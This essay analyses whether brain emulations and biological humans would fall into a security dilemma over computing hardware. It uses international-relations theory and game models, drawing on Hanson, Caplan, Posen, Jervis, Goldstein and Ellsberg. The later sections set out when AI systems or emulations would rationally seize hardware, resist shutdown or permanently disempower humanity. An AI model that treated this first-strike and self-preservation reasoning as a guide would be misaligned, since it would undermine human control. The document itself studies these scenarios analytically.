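# The security dilemma between brain emulations and biological humans over computing hardware

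## Brain emulations and the idea of a security dilemma

A brain emulation is software that copies a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has made one of a human being. If somebody did, the emulated person would depend on computing hardware and its power, cooling and network links, all of which other people could damage or switch off. Biological humans would then share the world with minds that might think faster than they do and could copy themselves many times in an afternoon. Each group would have some reason to fear the other, and the hardware would be the obvious thing to fight over. In international politics, a "security dilemma" is a situation in which the steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe. The question is whether such a dilemma would push emulations or biological humans to seize the hardware first, or whether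 the vulnerability of both sides would hold them back.

### What an emulation is and what it can do

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish sharply between emulation and simulation, following a framework that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published in 2008. A simulation only has to match a system's outputs, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the internal causes that produced them, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may write convincingly in the diarist's voice, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent an answer. An emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing. The distinction matters for conflict because anyone deciding whether to trust an emulation wants to know how it will behave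 in circumstances that no record of the person covers.

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) called such minds "uploads" and expected large social changes because they are software. They need hardware, probably tens of thousands of present-day AI chips for one mind, and they stop when it stops. They can also make copies of themselves. A machine reads the state of one emulation and writes it to a second computer while the first keeps running. The two minds are identical at that moment, then diverge as their experiences differ. A copy of a trained lawyer is already trained, so the population could grow as fast as factories make computers and somebody pays for them.

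The same ability lets emulations keep backups, which are stored copies of their state. If a fire destroys an emulation's computer, the latest backup can start on a new one, losing only the time since it was made. Hanson thought this could bring near immortality to those who could afford it. He also thought that thieves who got hold of one copy might run millions of copies as slaves, so uploads might be "somewhat paranoid about security" and prefer bodies whose skulls would self-destruct if anyone broke in.

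Speed is the least certain of these properties. Hanson imagined tiny uploads, on computers far beyond today's, running about 260 times faster than an ordinary brain. At that rate, a week for biological humans is five years for the emulation. On present-day chips, a ceiling of about five times human speed looks more plausible, because the thousands of chips that share one brain must all finish their calculations and exchange results before the next tenth of a millisecond of brain time can begin. Five weeks would then pass for the emulation in one human week, which is still an advantage in a crisis, but a far smaller one. Anyone who argues from the speed of emulations should therefore state which figure they assume.

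### Where the technology stands in 2026

To emulate a brain, researchers record its activity while the animal is alive, map its wiring by slicing and imaging the preserved brain after death, and build a computer model that combines the two. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly towards emulation. Most of their results concern very small animals. Models of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, now reproduce some of its basic movements in a simulated body. But researchers published the worm's first wiring diagram in 1986, and forty years later no one has faithfully emulated the worm.

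Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which took a decade to produce. With more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, it is the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. Six months earlier, the San Francisco company Eon Systems had seemed to go further. Its *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model of about 140,000 fly neurons joined to a virtual body, which follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean virtual dust off its antennae, and eats. Brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. The company acknowledges that its engineers chose by hand how a few neurons steer the body, that separate controllers trained to imitate real flies move the legs, and that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely absent.

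The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that, within weeks, Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team responded by connecting a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and training the combination to walk. If a worm's wiring can make a virtual fly walk, then walking is weak evidence that a model reproduces a fly's brain. Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, conceded that the company's model is "not a full blown copy of a fly". Eon still plans to emulate a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*.

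That would be a very large jump. The largest piece of mouse brain that researchers have densely mapped is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons. The mapped human sample is also one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and experts had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote. Supercomputers have run networks close to the size of a human brain, but with simplified neurons and without any real person's wiring, so these runs are more useful for testing the computers than for learning about minds.

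Emulating a brain is difficult partly because of its size, but also because nobody can yet reliably work out how neurons behave from a diagram of their connections. In a small transparent fish, researchers can make up for this by recording activity across most of the brain (about 80 per cent of it, in the best recordings). Physical limits rule this out in mammals for the foreseeable future, so a human emulation would have to rely on rules learned from smaller animals. The rules by which a brain changes itself are even less well understood, and most models leave them out. An emulation without them might talk sensibly for a few minutes but would form no lasting memories. It could hardly be a party to a dispute, because it would not remember promises or threats.

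In an article published alongside the survey, Schons guessed that the first convincing mouse emulation would come in the 2030s and the first human one by the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The guess assumes prior success with a brain of under a million neurons, and Schons said the human date could slip by another 20 to 50 years. Advanced AI could bring it forward, since tracing neurons through images and fitting models are computing tasks, and AI is already taking over much of the tracing. But tissue takes weeks to prepare, neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature, and any careful team would test the whole procedure on mice before destroying a human brain to scan it. Even with extremely capable AI, the work seems likely to take at least about a year. If human emulations come, they will therefore probably arrive after other kinds of powerful AI.

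### The security dilemma

The term "security dilemma" comes from the political scientist John Herz's *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Herz argued that the dilemma arises when groups live side by side and interact with no higher authority uniting them. Each group worries that others may attack or dominate it, so it gathers power to protect itself. This makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst. Their preparations then confirm the first group's worry, and the cycle repeats. Scholars call this account of conflict the spiral model, in contrast to the deterrence model, in which an aggressor attacks because its opponent looks weak or irresolute.

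The historian Herbert Butterfield reached much the same idea at the same time. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, Butterfield (1950) argued that people in the middle of a war see only the enemy's sins, while historians long afterwards often find a predicament that set two parties at cross-purposes, each of them half right. In his view, ordinary human greed and wilfulness are enough to cause terrible conflicts, without "a special criminal". Booth and Wheeler (2008) explain in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* that counter-fear was central for Butterfield. People know that their own intentions are peaceful, so they cannot enter into the fear they arouse in others. Butterfield saw no prospect of leaders overcoming this. *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'*, an article on Herz's thought, points out that Herz disagreed, and the disagreement bears directly on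 whether any arrangement between emulations and biological humans could help.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the definition in general use today: many of the ways in which a state tries to make itself safer make others less safe. By contrast, individuals can usually protect themselves without endangering anyone else, for example by putting bars on their windows. Jervis's example of the dilemma is the British navy. Britain had long needed a fleet strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies. When Germany began building a powerful navy before the First World War, Britain objected that it could only be a weapon against Britain. Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas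 no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin.

Jervis calls this half correct. The German navy was indeed meant for use against Britain. But the British fleet could threaten German trade and colonies in every quarrel, whatever British ministers intended, which the Germans knew and the British often overlooked. Both fear and ambition were therefore at work, rather than just a misunderstanding between two innocent parties. That is probably usual, and it would be reasonable to expect the same of emulations and biological humans.

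### Preemptive and preventive attack

Fear can lead to two kinds of first strike, which people confuse in everyday speech. A preemptive attack is made because the other side seems about to strike. For example, emulations might notice engineers isolating the power supply to their data centre, conclude that a shutdown is hours away, and take control of the building. A preventive attack is made because the other side will be stronger later, even if it plans nothing now. A government might see no current threat but calculate that emulations will run the power grid in ten years, and shut them down while it still can.

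Jervis describes the fears behind both preemptive and preventive war. In the preemptive case, the easier a state is to destroy, the more reason it has to attack at slight provocation, while a state that can survive a surprise attack can wait to see what the other does. The preventive case involves fear of what a rival may do later. Jervis observes that even a state content with the status quo may become dissatisfied, since its leaders cannot bind their successors or even themselves. Thucydides attributed the war between Athens and Sparta to the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta. The British theorist Martin Wight took such fear seriously as a cause of preventive war, and in *Gain, Fear and Glory* he calls it "a rational apprehension of contingent evil", as opposed to unreasoning emotion.

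The remedies also differ. A well-protected data centre with backups elsewhere would give emulations less reason to strike first, because they could survive an attack. It would not reassure a government worried about the threat from emulations over the next decade, and might well increase that worry.

### Human motives and the fear of others

One argument suggests that the dilemma need not arise. *Whole brain emulation*, a page by the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, draws on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for the point that emulations could inherit human motives. It is unclear what goals many other kinds of advanced AI have, or whether they have any. A copy of a whole human brain seems more likely to want roughly what the original person wanted, which is a reason to think emulations would be safer than other AI.

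80,000 Hours cautions that emulations' human motives might not survive in a strange digital environment, and that humans can be selfish and cruel to begin with. Drugs and lost sleep change how people feel and learn, so an emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might also become someone rather different from the person scanned. Hanson adds that values could shift more slowly through copying. If some emulations are keener than others to make copies, their values will spread through the population, and the typical emulation may eventually care about different things from the typical human.

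Even if the inheritance works perfectly and every emulation is a decent person, the security dilemma remains, because it depends on fear and on each side being within the other's reach, not on bad motives. Booth and Wheeler say that people responsible for national security think roughly that others have nothing to fear from them, but that others' motives, even if peaceful now, might change. Decent people often reason this way. A faithful copy of one would want to go on living and would be wary of strangers who could switch it off. Human motives may well make emulations less likely to want to harm anyone for gain, which would reduce one cause of war, and may help each side guess what the other is thinking, but they would leave the other cause, fear, about as strong as before.

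The few people who have written about conflict with emulations include Hanson, Carl Shulman, and Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg, who wrote together. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have written about war between humans and AI systems more generally. Nobody appears to have fully applied the theory of the security dilemma to emulations. Scholars developed the theory for states, which have territory and armies and are hard to destroy, so each of its steps needs to be rechecked for minds that can restart from a backup but cannot run unless somebody supplies electricity.

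## Would there be two opposed sides with no authority above them?

The security dilemma arises only between groups that act more or less as units, and only when no authority can protect them all. States fit these conditions fairly well, but emulations and biological humans might not. The first emulations would wake up in a country that already had police, courts and electricity regulators. They would have colleagues, relatives and friends who were biological humans, and they would disagree with one another as people do. If they never form a side, or if a government reliably protects everybody's life and hardware, then Jervis's account of Britain and Germany is of little relevance to them.

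### Why short people do not kill tall people

Hanson made this objection in 1994 with a deliberately silly comparison. Some people worried that uploads would take over by force and refuse to repay their loans. He replied by asking what would happen if short people rose up tonight and killed all the tall people. Most societies contain many groups that could seize power if their members coordinated, yet they rarely try. Short people have tall friends, and they know that one massacre could be followed by another along any other line, perhaps against blond people next week.

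Hanson thought this reasoning failed for groups that live apart. Neighbouring nations go to war, ethnic minorities rebel against governments run by other ethnicities, and slaves rebel. He therefore advised societies to integrate uploads as fully as possible, letting them work beside ordinary people and borrow, lend and trade through the same institutions. He thought it might be a mistake to banish them to space or the sea to spare other people the shock, and that it might be worse to treat them as property or tax them especially heavily. Earlier in the same essay he had preferred a tax on uploads to a ban, so his warning about taxes depends largely on what counts as heavy. In a footnote he extends the argument to any AI capable of wanting to revolt.

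The point about blond people assumes that any dividing line is as likely as another to produce opposed sides. Caselli and Coleman (2013) give a reason to doubt this in *On the Theory of Ethnic Conflict*. In their model, a group that seizes a country's land, mines or government must stop the losers from joining the winning group and claiming a share. The harder it is to pass as a winner, the more each winner keeps and the more tempting the seizure. Skin colour makes passing almost impossible, and religion makes it difficult. Language is a weaker barrier because children can learn it. Body size is one of the markers in their historical examples, so Hanson's question was less absurd than he intended.

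By this test, the line between emulations and biological humans would be very sharp. An emulation might pass as a biological human on the telephone, but not in a physical examination. A biological human could become an emulation by uploading, but only if whoever controlled the hardware allowed it. A group of biological humans, such as blond people, could therefore watch emulations' computers being seized without much fear for themselves.

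The prize would also be unusually large. Caselli and Coleman assume that a conqueror cannot take people's skills, but anyone who seized an emulated lawyer and the computers would have the lawyer's skills too. In their model, a larger prize does not always make conflict more likely, because it also gives the losers more reason to infiltrate the winners. Emulations could not infiltrate, so this offsetting effect would be absent.

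Friendship, trade and habit are the stronger part of Hanson's case. A sharp division between groups is evidently not enough to start a war. Fearon and Laitin point out in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* that peaceful relations between ethnic groups are far more common than large-scale violence. They credit formal and informal institutions that contain quarrels between individuals before whole groups join in.

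### Living apart

Research on segregation gives Hanson's advice only partial support. Corvalan and Vargas (2015), in *Segregation and conflict*, found more conflict of every intensity, from protests to civil wars, where ethnic or language groups live apart. But segregation was associated with conflicts escalating and continuing, and was unrelated to their outbreak. *Segregation and the Onset of Civil War* reports, by contrast, that segregation helps predict when civil wars begin.

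Klašnja and Novta (2016), in *Segregation, Polarization, and Ethnic Conflict*, modelled how fighting spreads once it has started, with one group's success in a district encouraging its members to attack in the next. More segregation meant less fighting in highly polarised societies and more fighting in less polarised ones. They found the same pattern in Hindu–Muslim riots in India and in the Bosnian war. A population split into roughly equal groups of emulations and biological humans would be highly polarised, so mixing the two might make a war worse if one started, even if it made war less likely.

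These studies are about where people live, which is harder to define for an emulation, since it could spend its days with human colleagues while its computers stood in a desert. Hanson's later forecast, in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), has the two populations living almost entirely apart. As Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* summarises it, emulations would crowd into a few cities near the poles or the sea, where cooling is easier. These cities would be very hot and would have no room to spare for biological humans. Hanson thus predicts, on engineering grounds, much of the segregation he warned against in 1994. Friendships might survive at a distance, but the emulations' hardware would be concentrated in a few places that biological humans had little reason to visit and could easily locate.

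### Property that both sides rely on

*The Age of Em* offers another reason for restraint. Biological humans would own everything at the start, so they could live on their investments, as retirees do. Workers today do not kill retirees and take their savings, partly because they know and love some of them, and partly because doing so would endanger the legal and financial system that protects the workers' own property. Emulations who depended on the same system as humans might hesitate for the same reasons. Biological humans who lived on the earnings of emulations would also have a reason not to switch them off, since they would lose their income.

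The economist Bryan Caplan challenged this argument in a review on Econlib. Emulations in the book live through thousands of years for each human year. Caplan calculated that if each generation had only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, the risk in a single human year would be about 40 per cent.

That figure requires about a hundred generations a year. If a generation lasts thirty years, emulations would have to run about 3,000 times faster than humans. At 260 times human speed, the figure in Hanson's 1994 essay, the same assumptions give an annual risk of about 4 per cent. At five times human speed, a generation takes six human years and the annual risk is below 0.1 per cent. Caplan also chose the 0.5 per cent for illustration and applied it equally to every generation, although a legal order that had already lasted ninety generations would probably be sturdier than a new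 one. He is right, though, that laws could be ancient and stable by the standards of fast emulations and still fail within a biological human's lifetime.

Hanson replied on Econlib that he had offered "a reasonable hope", which is much weaker than telling people not to worry. After the two men debated in public that October, Caplan reported on Econlib (2016) that Hanson saw a 30 per cent chance of emulations exterminating mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson commented below the post that he had meant 30 per cent at most. Even with that correction, he is unlikely to have thought that shared property law gave biological humans much protection.

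### If emulations are property themselves

Emulations can rely on property law only if they can own things. Caplan (2016) expects the law to treat most of them as other people's property, because most people would not regard them as human. Their makers would decide whose brain to copy and what situation the copies woke up in. An owner could threaten a few dozen copies with death, see how much they achieved, and demand as much from all the rest. Above all, owners would choose docile people to copy, and so would have little reason to fear an organised rebellion. In another post on Econlib (2016), Caplan added that docile slaves are more profitable, because nobody has to spend resources on frightening them. He expects people to treat emulations worse than animals, and more like characters in a video game. This does not trouble him, because he doubts that emulations would be conscious.

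Hanson responded by reading about the economics of slavery. In Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery*, he treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate property rights, so that a worker could lose one and keep the others. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, he reported that he could find no rationale for claiming that all emulations would be slaves, and even less for claiming that they would be docile and robot-like. He also argued that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine physical work. Caplan countered that Stalin's nuclear scientists had worked in fear of execution and built a bomb quickly. The disagreement cannot be settled from historical cases, because no slave owner has ever been able to run tests on copies of a worker.

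Caplan's world is also easier to believe in if emulations are slow. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, calculated that an owner who checked on fast emulations once a day would leave them unsupervised for three or four years of their own time, about as long as the longest sea voyages of past centuries. At five times human speed, they would be unsupervised for five days of their own time.

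If owners managed to select for perfect docility, there would be no second side, and biological humans would need to fear only one another. They might fear one another more than before, because an emulation that obeys its owner will also obey an order to sabotage a rival's data centre. But perfect docility would be hard to achieve, since somebody who works hard without complaint may still very much want to live. The earliest emulations may not be chosen for obedience, either. Hanson suggested that many might come from cryonics patients, people who had their bodies frozen after death in the hope of revival, since permission to dissect their brains might be easier to get.

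If selection for docility failed even for a minority of emulations, owning them would make the danger worse. The police would protect an owner's computers from the emulations running on them but would not protect the emulations from the owner, so the country would have an authority that emulations could not appeal to. Docile and rebellious emulations would also share one legal status and so one grievance, which is the sharp segregation that Hanson thought led to revolt. Caplan wrote in his review that if emulations resembled ordinary people as closely as Hanson supposes, they would end human dominance "with fire and blood". His confidence that they will not depends entirely on their being docile.

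### Groups inside a state

Political scientists have already applied the security dilemma to groups within countries. Posen (1993), in *The Security Dilemma and Ethnic Conflict*, asked what happens when a multi-ethnic state collapses and the groups that depended on it must suddenly protect themselves. Such groups have few heavy weapons, so their strength depends on how many people will fight and how united they are. Each group therefore sees its neighbour's solidarity as a military threat, even if the neighbour only wants protection. To judge their neighbours' intentions, people look at what the others did the last time nobody restrained them, and the accounts they rely on are usually exaggerated. The danger is greatest where part of one group lives in small enclaves surrounded by the other. An enclave may not survive a siege for long, so the rest of the group may decide that only a fast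 attack can save it.

Posen's main example is the war between Serbs and Croats. Nearly 500,000 Serbs died in Yugoslavia during the Second World War, most of them civilians murdered in terrorist raids, and Serbs remembered the brutality of Croatia's wartime regime. Croats had lived for decades in a country that Serbs largely dominated, and they feared a Serbian bid for control once communism fell. In the spring of 1990, Croatia's government reclassified its Serbs as a minority, asked them to take a loyalty oath and planned to replace Serbian police officers with Croats. That August, Serbs in Dalmatia set up armed roadblocks to defend a referendum on autonomy. By October the Yugoslav army was impounding heavy weapons stored in Croatia, and the Croats hurried their own preparations. Serbia was much stronger, but it expected Croatia to gain allies and arms, which gave it a reason to fight soon.

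A data centre full of emulations would be an island of this kind. Other people would surround it and supply its power, and the emulations could not walk away. A clan of copies might also show more solidarity than any ethnic group, which would alarm biological humans even if the clan meant no harm. Neither side would have a record of how the other behaves when unrestrained. Emulations would probably judge by how their owners or employers had treated them so far, and biological humans might judge by what they had seen in films.

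Posen's critics doubt that ethnic groups behave as units. Mueller (2000), in *The Banality of “Ethnic War”*, shows how few people wanted to fight in Yugoslavia. In a 1990 poll, 61 per cent of respondents rejected outright the idea that each of the country's nations should have its own state. When the war came, only half of Serbia's reservists reported for duty, and in Belgrade only 15 per cent did. Much of the army fell apart, so politicians freed criminals and recruited football hooligans to do the killing. Mueller concludes that almost any large, disciplined army could have stopped them fairly easily.

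This is a serious objection to Posen, but it is weaker when applied to emulations. A government that needs soldiers has to persuade or compel thousands of people, most of whom would rather not fight. An emulated militant with enough computers could make an army by copying one willing recruit. Biological humans would not need an army to do great harm either, since a few saboteurs could cut the power to a data centre. Posen himself observed that attacks by small bands of fanatics confirm the other group's fears, while leaders deny all responsibility, so two sides might form only after the first attack.

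The political scientist Steve Saideman disagrees with Posen for a different reason. In *Ethnic Security Dilemma Regrets* (Duck of Minerva, 2015), he argues that groups compete mainly for control of the government, because the state's police and army are the greatest threat any group faces. He adds that intermixed groups may be cautious because they know how vulnerable they are.

His version fits emulations better than Posen's because it does not require a state to collapse. A government that can order a grid operator to disconnect a data centre is the greatest danger to the emulations running there. Without the vote, they have no say over their own power supply, but if they can vote, a few of them could copy themselves into a majority and take over the government that protects biological humans. Hanson noted in 1994 that "one man, one vote" would need substantial changes. Without a workable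 replacement, even a functioning democracy could contain a security dilemma.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein reaches a similar conclusion about AI systems whose abilities are roughly human and whose goals conflict with ours. He argues that they could fight a war without a government of their own, as long as they could act collectively well enough to compete with human states. That collective action might begin with strikes against the companies that use them and grow into pooled funds and a police force. They could also fight a civil war or a guerrilla war inside an existing country, as ethnic groups do. Goldstein thinks governments will most likely allow AI systems to be enslaved, which would give the systems a powerful incentive to rebel. He sees a particular danger in states with weak institutions, where a successful rebellion could create an AI state.

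Emulations would start with one advantage over other AI systems, because they would remember strikes, unions and armies from their lives as biological humans. But they would make poor guerrillas. A human guerrilla can hide in a forest and live on very little, whereas a running emulation would use enough electricity for any power company to notice. An emulation could hide as a stored backup, but it could not fight while it wasn't running.

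### Other ways to divide the world

States may well remain the main rivals. Hanson expected that if one country banned uploads, another would develop them. If two hostile countries each had millions of emulations in their laboratories and ministries, an attack on one country's data centres would be an attack on its economy and defences, and its human citizens would have good reason to protect its emulations. The security dilemma would then apply to the two countries much as Jervis described it, with emulations and biological humans on both sides.

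Emulations might also fight among themselves. The population in *The Age of Em* descends from a thousand people or fewer, and each of them gives rise to a clan that may have billions of members. Reason mentions possible conflicts between cities, between fast and slow emulations, and between rich and poor clans. The clans would all need the same computers, cooling and electricity, so their closest rivals would usually be other clans. A losing clan might offer an alliance to the biological humans who ran the power stations, so those humans would be foolish to treat all emulations as one enemy.

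AI systems are a third party that most writing about emulations leaves out. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo from 2026, finds that early investment in emulation is valuable mainly in a narrow scenario where a global moratorium on AI gives the technology time to mature. Without such a moratorium, AI systems would probably already be running the data centres, the power grid and much of the security around both by the time emulations arrived. Biological humans could then cut the power only through those systems, and emulations would have to get past them to prevent a shutdown. AI systems that obeyed the government would make it a far stronger authority, able to protect both populations or crush either. If the AI systems obeyed nobody, emulations and biological humans would both be vulnerable to them and would have good reason to work together.

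Goldstein argues that whether the AI side is a single agent, a swarm of copies or a loose union matters less than the structure of the conflict. That seems right where everyone on a side faces the same danger. If a court stops one emulation for fraud, the others have little to fear. But a power cut stops every emulation in the data centre, including those that sympathise with the government, and a law that lets owners delete emulations at will threatens emulations everywhere. Emulations with nothing else in common would then share an interest in controlling the hardware. An attack on the power grid would unite biological humans in much the same way.

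Treating emulations and biological humans as two opposed sides is therefore a fair simplification when threats affect whole populations, the state is unable or unwilling to protect one of them, and no larger rivalry gives people better allies in the other population. A single country that treats emulations as property and keeps most of them in a few data centres comes close to meeting these conditions. Two hostile countries that each have emulated and biological citizens fail the third. In a well-integrated society, the simplification might hold only for a few days after an attack, while nobody knew who was responsible, but people could do a lot of damage in that time.

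## When fear of attack makes striking first the better choice

Suppose emulations and biological humans have become opposed sides, each could cripple the other, and no government protects both. Whether either side strikes first then depends on what it could gain by attacking, what it could lose by waiting, and what it expects the other to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to separate these factors. Depending on the stakes, fear of attack may lead a side to strike, lead it to back down, or make no difference because the side would attack anyway.

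### Three games

Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* offers the closest existing model, although it is about AI systems with goals of their own rather than emulations. Humans and AI each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to attack or leave the other alone. For humans, attacking means shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking full control of it. For the AI, it means permanently disempowering humanity. If both attack, each gets 1000 units of value. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5000 and the victim gets 0. If neither attacks, each gets 3000.

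With these payoffs, attacking is better whatever the other side does. If the other side attacks, a side gets 1000 units by attacking and nothing by refraining. If the other side refrains, a side gets 5000 by attacking and 3000 by refraining. Both therefore attack and end up with 2000 units in total, when they would have had 6000 if both had refrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trusting the other side to refrain strengthens the incentive to attack, since attacking brings an extra 2000 against an opponent who is sure to refrain but only an extra 1000 against one who is sure to attack.

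Salib and Goldstein say that only the relationships between the numbers matter, not their exact values. They assume that the two sides have conflicting goals, so each regards what the other consumes as wasted. A successful attack lets the winner use the resources that the loser would have used. But attacking also uses up weapons, destroys things the attacker wanted and may provoke a counterattack. If both sides attack, they destroy more than if only one does. Finally, offence has the advantage, so it is better to attack than to wait and defend. Humans cannot switch off the AI systems in the model at will, but those systems are not strong enough to win without risk.

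Changing these assumptions can produce a different game. The table gives one side's payoffs in three games, and the other side's payoffs mirror them. The prisoner's dilemma numbers come from Salib and Goldstein, and the other two columns use altered versions for illustration.

| Outcome for one side | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| It attacks, the other refrains | 5000 | 2500 | 5000 |
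| Both refrain | 3000 | 3000 | 3000 |
| Both attack | 1000 | 1000 | 0 |
| It refrains, the other attacks | 0 | 0 | 1000 |

The stag hunt takes its name from a story of Rousseau's that Jervis uses to explain why states that all want peace may still fail to get it. A group of hunters can trap a stag and all eat well if everyone stays at his post. If one runs after a rabbit, he gets a smaller meal and the others get nothing. Every hunter would rather have the stag, but one who doubts that the others will stay should go for the rabbit. In the same way, a side in the stag hunt column does best if neither attacks, and its only reason to attack is fear that the other side will.

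Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A crash is the worst result for both. A war that destroyed the power grid both populations depended on might have similar payoffs. A side that was sure of being attacked would then do better to give in, so fear would discourage it from striking, but the other side would have a strong reason to make threats. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find that each side's aggression encourages the other's if losses from conflict are small and moving first is a large advantage. Otherwise, one side's aggression makes the other more inclined to back down.

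Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a stag hunt or chicken might fit humans and AI. They chose the prisoner's dilemma because it is the best-known model of life without a government and the hardest of the three games to escape. That difficulty makes it a good test of remedies, but it is not evidence that real opponents have the preferences the game assumes. Amadae (2015), in *Prisoners of Reason*, criticises nuclear strategy on similar grounds. The economist Thomas Schelling assumed that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to live in peace. Because neither could be sure of the other, he modelled their standoff as a prisoner's dilemma, though in that game each side would attack even if the other were certain to remain peaceful. Amadae argues that this choice of model helped to make the pursuit of dominance look like ordinary self-defence.

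A stag hunt is more plausible for emulations than for an AI whose goals nobody understands, because most emulated people would consider a world without their biological friends and relatives much worse than a shared one. That is why the payoff from attacking a peaceful opponent drops from 5000 to 2500.

But the biological side's payoffs have to change too. If most people regard emulations as equipment, as Caplan expects, their government might still value taking control at 5000 and attack whatever the emulations did. Emulations who foresaw this would get 1000 by attacking and 0 by holding back, so they would attack despite their affection for humanity.

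### How much trust peace requires

In a stag hunt, the better choice depends on how likely the other side is to refrain. Call that probability *p*. A side that refrains gets 3000 if the other refrains and 0 if it attacks, which averages 3000*p*. A side that attacks gets 2500 or 1000, which averages 2500*p* + 1000(1 − *p*). Refraining is at least as good when

3000*p* ≥ 2500*p* + 1000(1 − *p*),

which simplifies to 1500*p* ≥ 1000, or *p* ≥ 2/3. Each side should therefore refrain if it thinks the other at least two-thirds likely to do the same. It can tolerate a one-in-three chance of being attacked, and at any higher risk it should attack, even though it would much prefer peace.

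Suppose emulations also have backups, so that if they refrain and are attacked, they keep 800 units instead of losing everything. Refraining then averages 3000*p* + 800(1 − *p*). The condition becomes 500*p* ≥ 200(1 − *p*), so *p* ≥ 2/7, or about 29 per cent. Refraining could now be the better choice even if emulations thought an attack more likely than not. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how much an emulation would value its life or a government its power grid, but they show that the amount of trust needed can depend strongly on how bad the worst outcome is.

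Jervis thought the fear of being exploited drove the security dilemma most strongly. A hunter who will starve without a meal today will probably chase the rabbit even if he trusts his companions. In Jervis's example of how insurance can help, white Rhodesians in the 1970s were mostly willing to stay if others stayed, but nobody wanted to be among the last to leave, when property would fetch little. A proposed guarantee of fair payment to anyone who left would have made them more likely to stay, because they would no longer have needed to leave before everyone else.

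Backups would not always help this much. The threshold is the loss from refraining when the other side attacks (1000 − 0 in the first example), divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from refraining when the other side also refrains (3000 − 2500). If backups also made a war in which both sides attacked less damaging, raising that payoff from 1000 to 1800, the loss from refraining would again be 1000 and the threshold would return to two-thirds. Backups help most when they protect a peaceful side from a surprise attack but leave a full war terrible for everyone. Jervis makes much the same point about states, arguing that the safest arrangement is one in which a state can survive being cheated but would lose heavily if cooperation broke down.

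The advantage of striking first can also strongly affect whether a side attacks. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, calculated a threshold for nuclear attack that he called the "critical risk". He assumed that a side that decides to strike will succeed in striking first. Its critical risk is the value of peace minus the value of striking first, divided by the value of peace minus the value of being struck first. A side should strike if it thinks the probability of being attacked is higher than this.

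With the stag hunt payoffs, the critical risk is 500/3000, or one in six, which is half the risk a side could tolerate when the attacks were simultaneous. Backups worth 800 raise it only to 500/2200, or 23 per cent. A side that could disarm its opponent in one strike would still do much better by attacking than by waiting and relying on its backups.

Ellsberg therefore looked for ways to make striking first less rewarding. He favoured weapons that could survive an attack but added little to the ability to launch one, such as missiles on submarines. He warned against putting slow, unprotected missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union could destroy them at the start of a surprise attack, so they would do little to punish one. But they would be useful for an American first strike, which would make the Soviet Union more likely to act on a false alarm.

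The same reasoning suggests that emulations' backups might do more to restrain a government than to calm the emulations. If a raid on a data centre could not permanently destroy the emulations running there, a government might value striking first at 1500 instead of 2500. Its critical risk would then rise from one in six to one in two, and emulations would have less reason to fear the government.

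### How fear feeds on itself

So far *p* has been a fixed number, but it is one side's guess about an opponent who is making the same kind of guess. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players who understood this could still reason their way into a war. In his example, which Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) retell in *Arms Races and Conflict*, a homeowner and a burglar come face to face, both with guns. Perhaps neither wants to shoot, but each may think the other is about to shoot in self-defence, and each knows that the other is thinking this too.

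In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) worked out when such fears grow until peace is impossible. In their model, two governments decide simultaneously whether to arm. Nearly all governments would prefer that neither side armed, but a few would arm in any circumstances, and no government knows which kind it faces.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 2 per cent of the leaderships a side might face would attack whatever happened. Another 3 per cent are nervous enough to strike at a 2 per cent risk of attack, which brings the total to 5 per cent. A further 5 per cent would strike at a 5 per cent risk, making 10 per cent. The next group would tolerate a 5 per cent risk but not 10 per cent, so it strikes as well. If there are enough nervous leaderships at every level, the total climbs until everyone attacks. Both sides can therefore reason their way to war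 within hours, without any new event to provoke it, even though each thinks it very unlikely that the other wants one.

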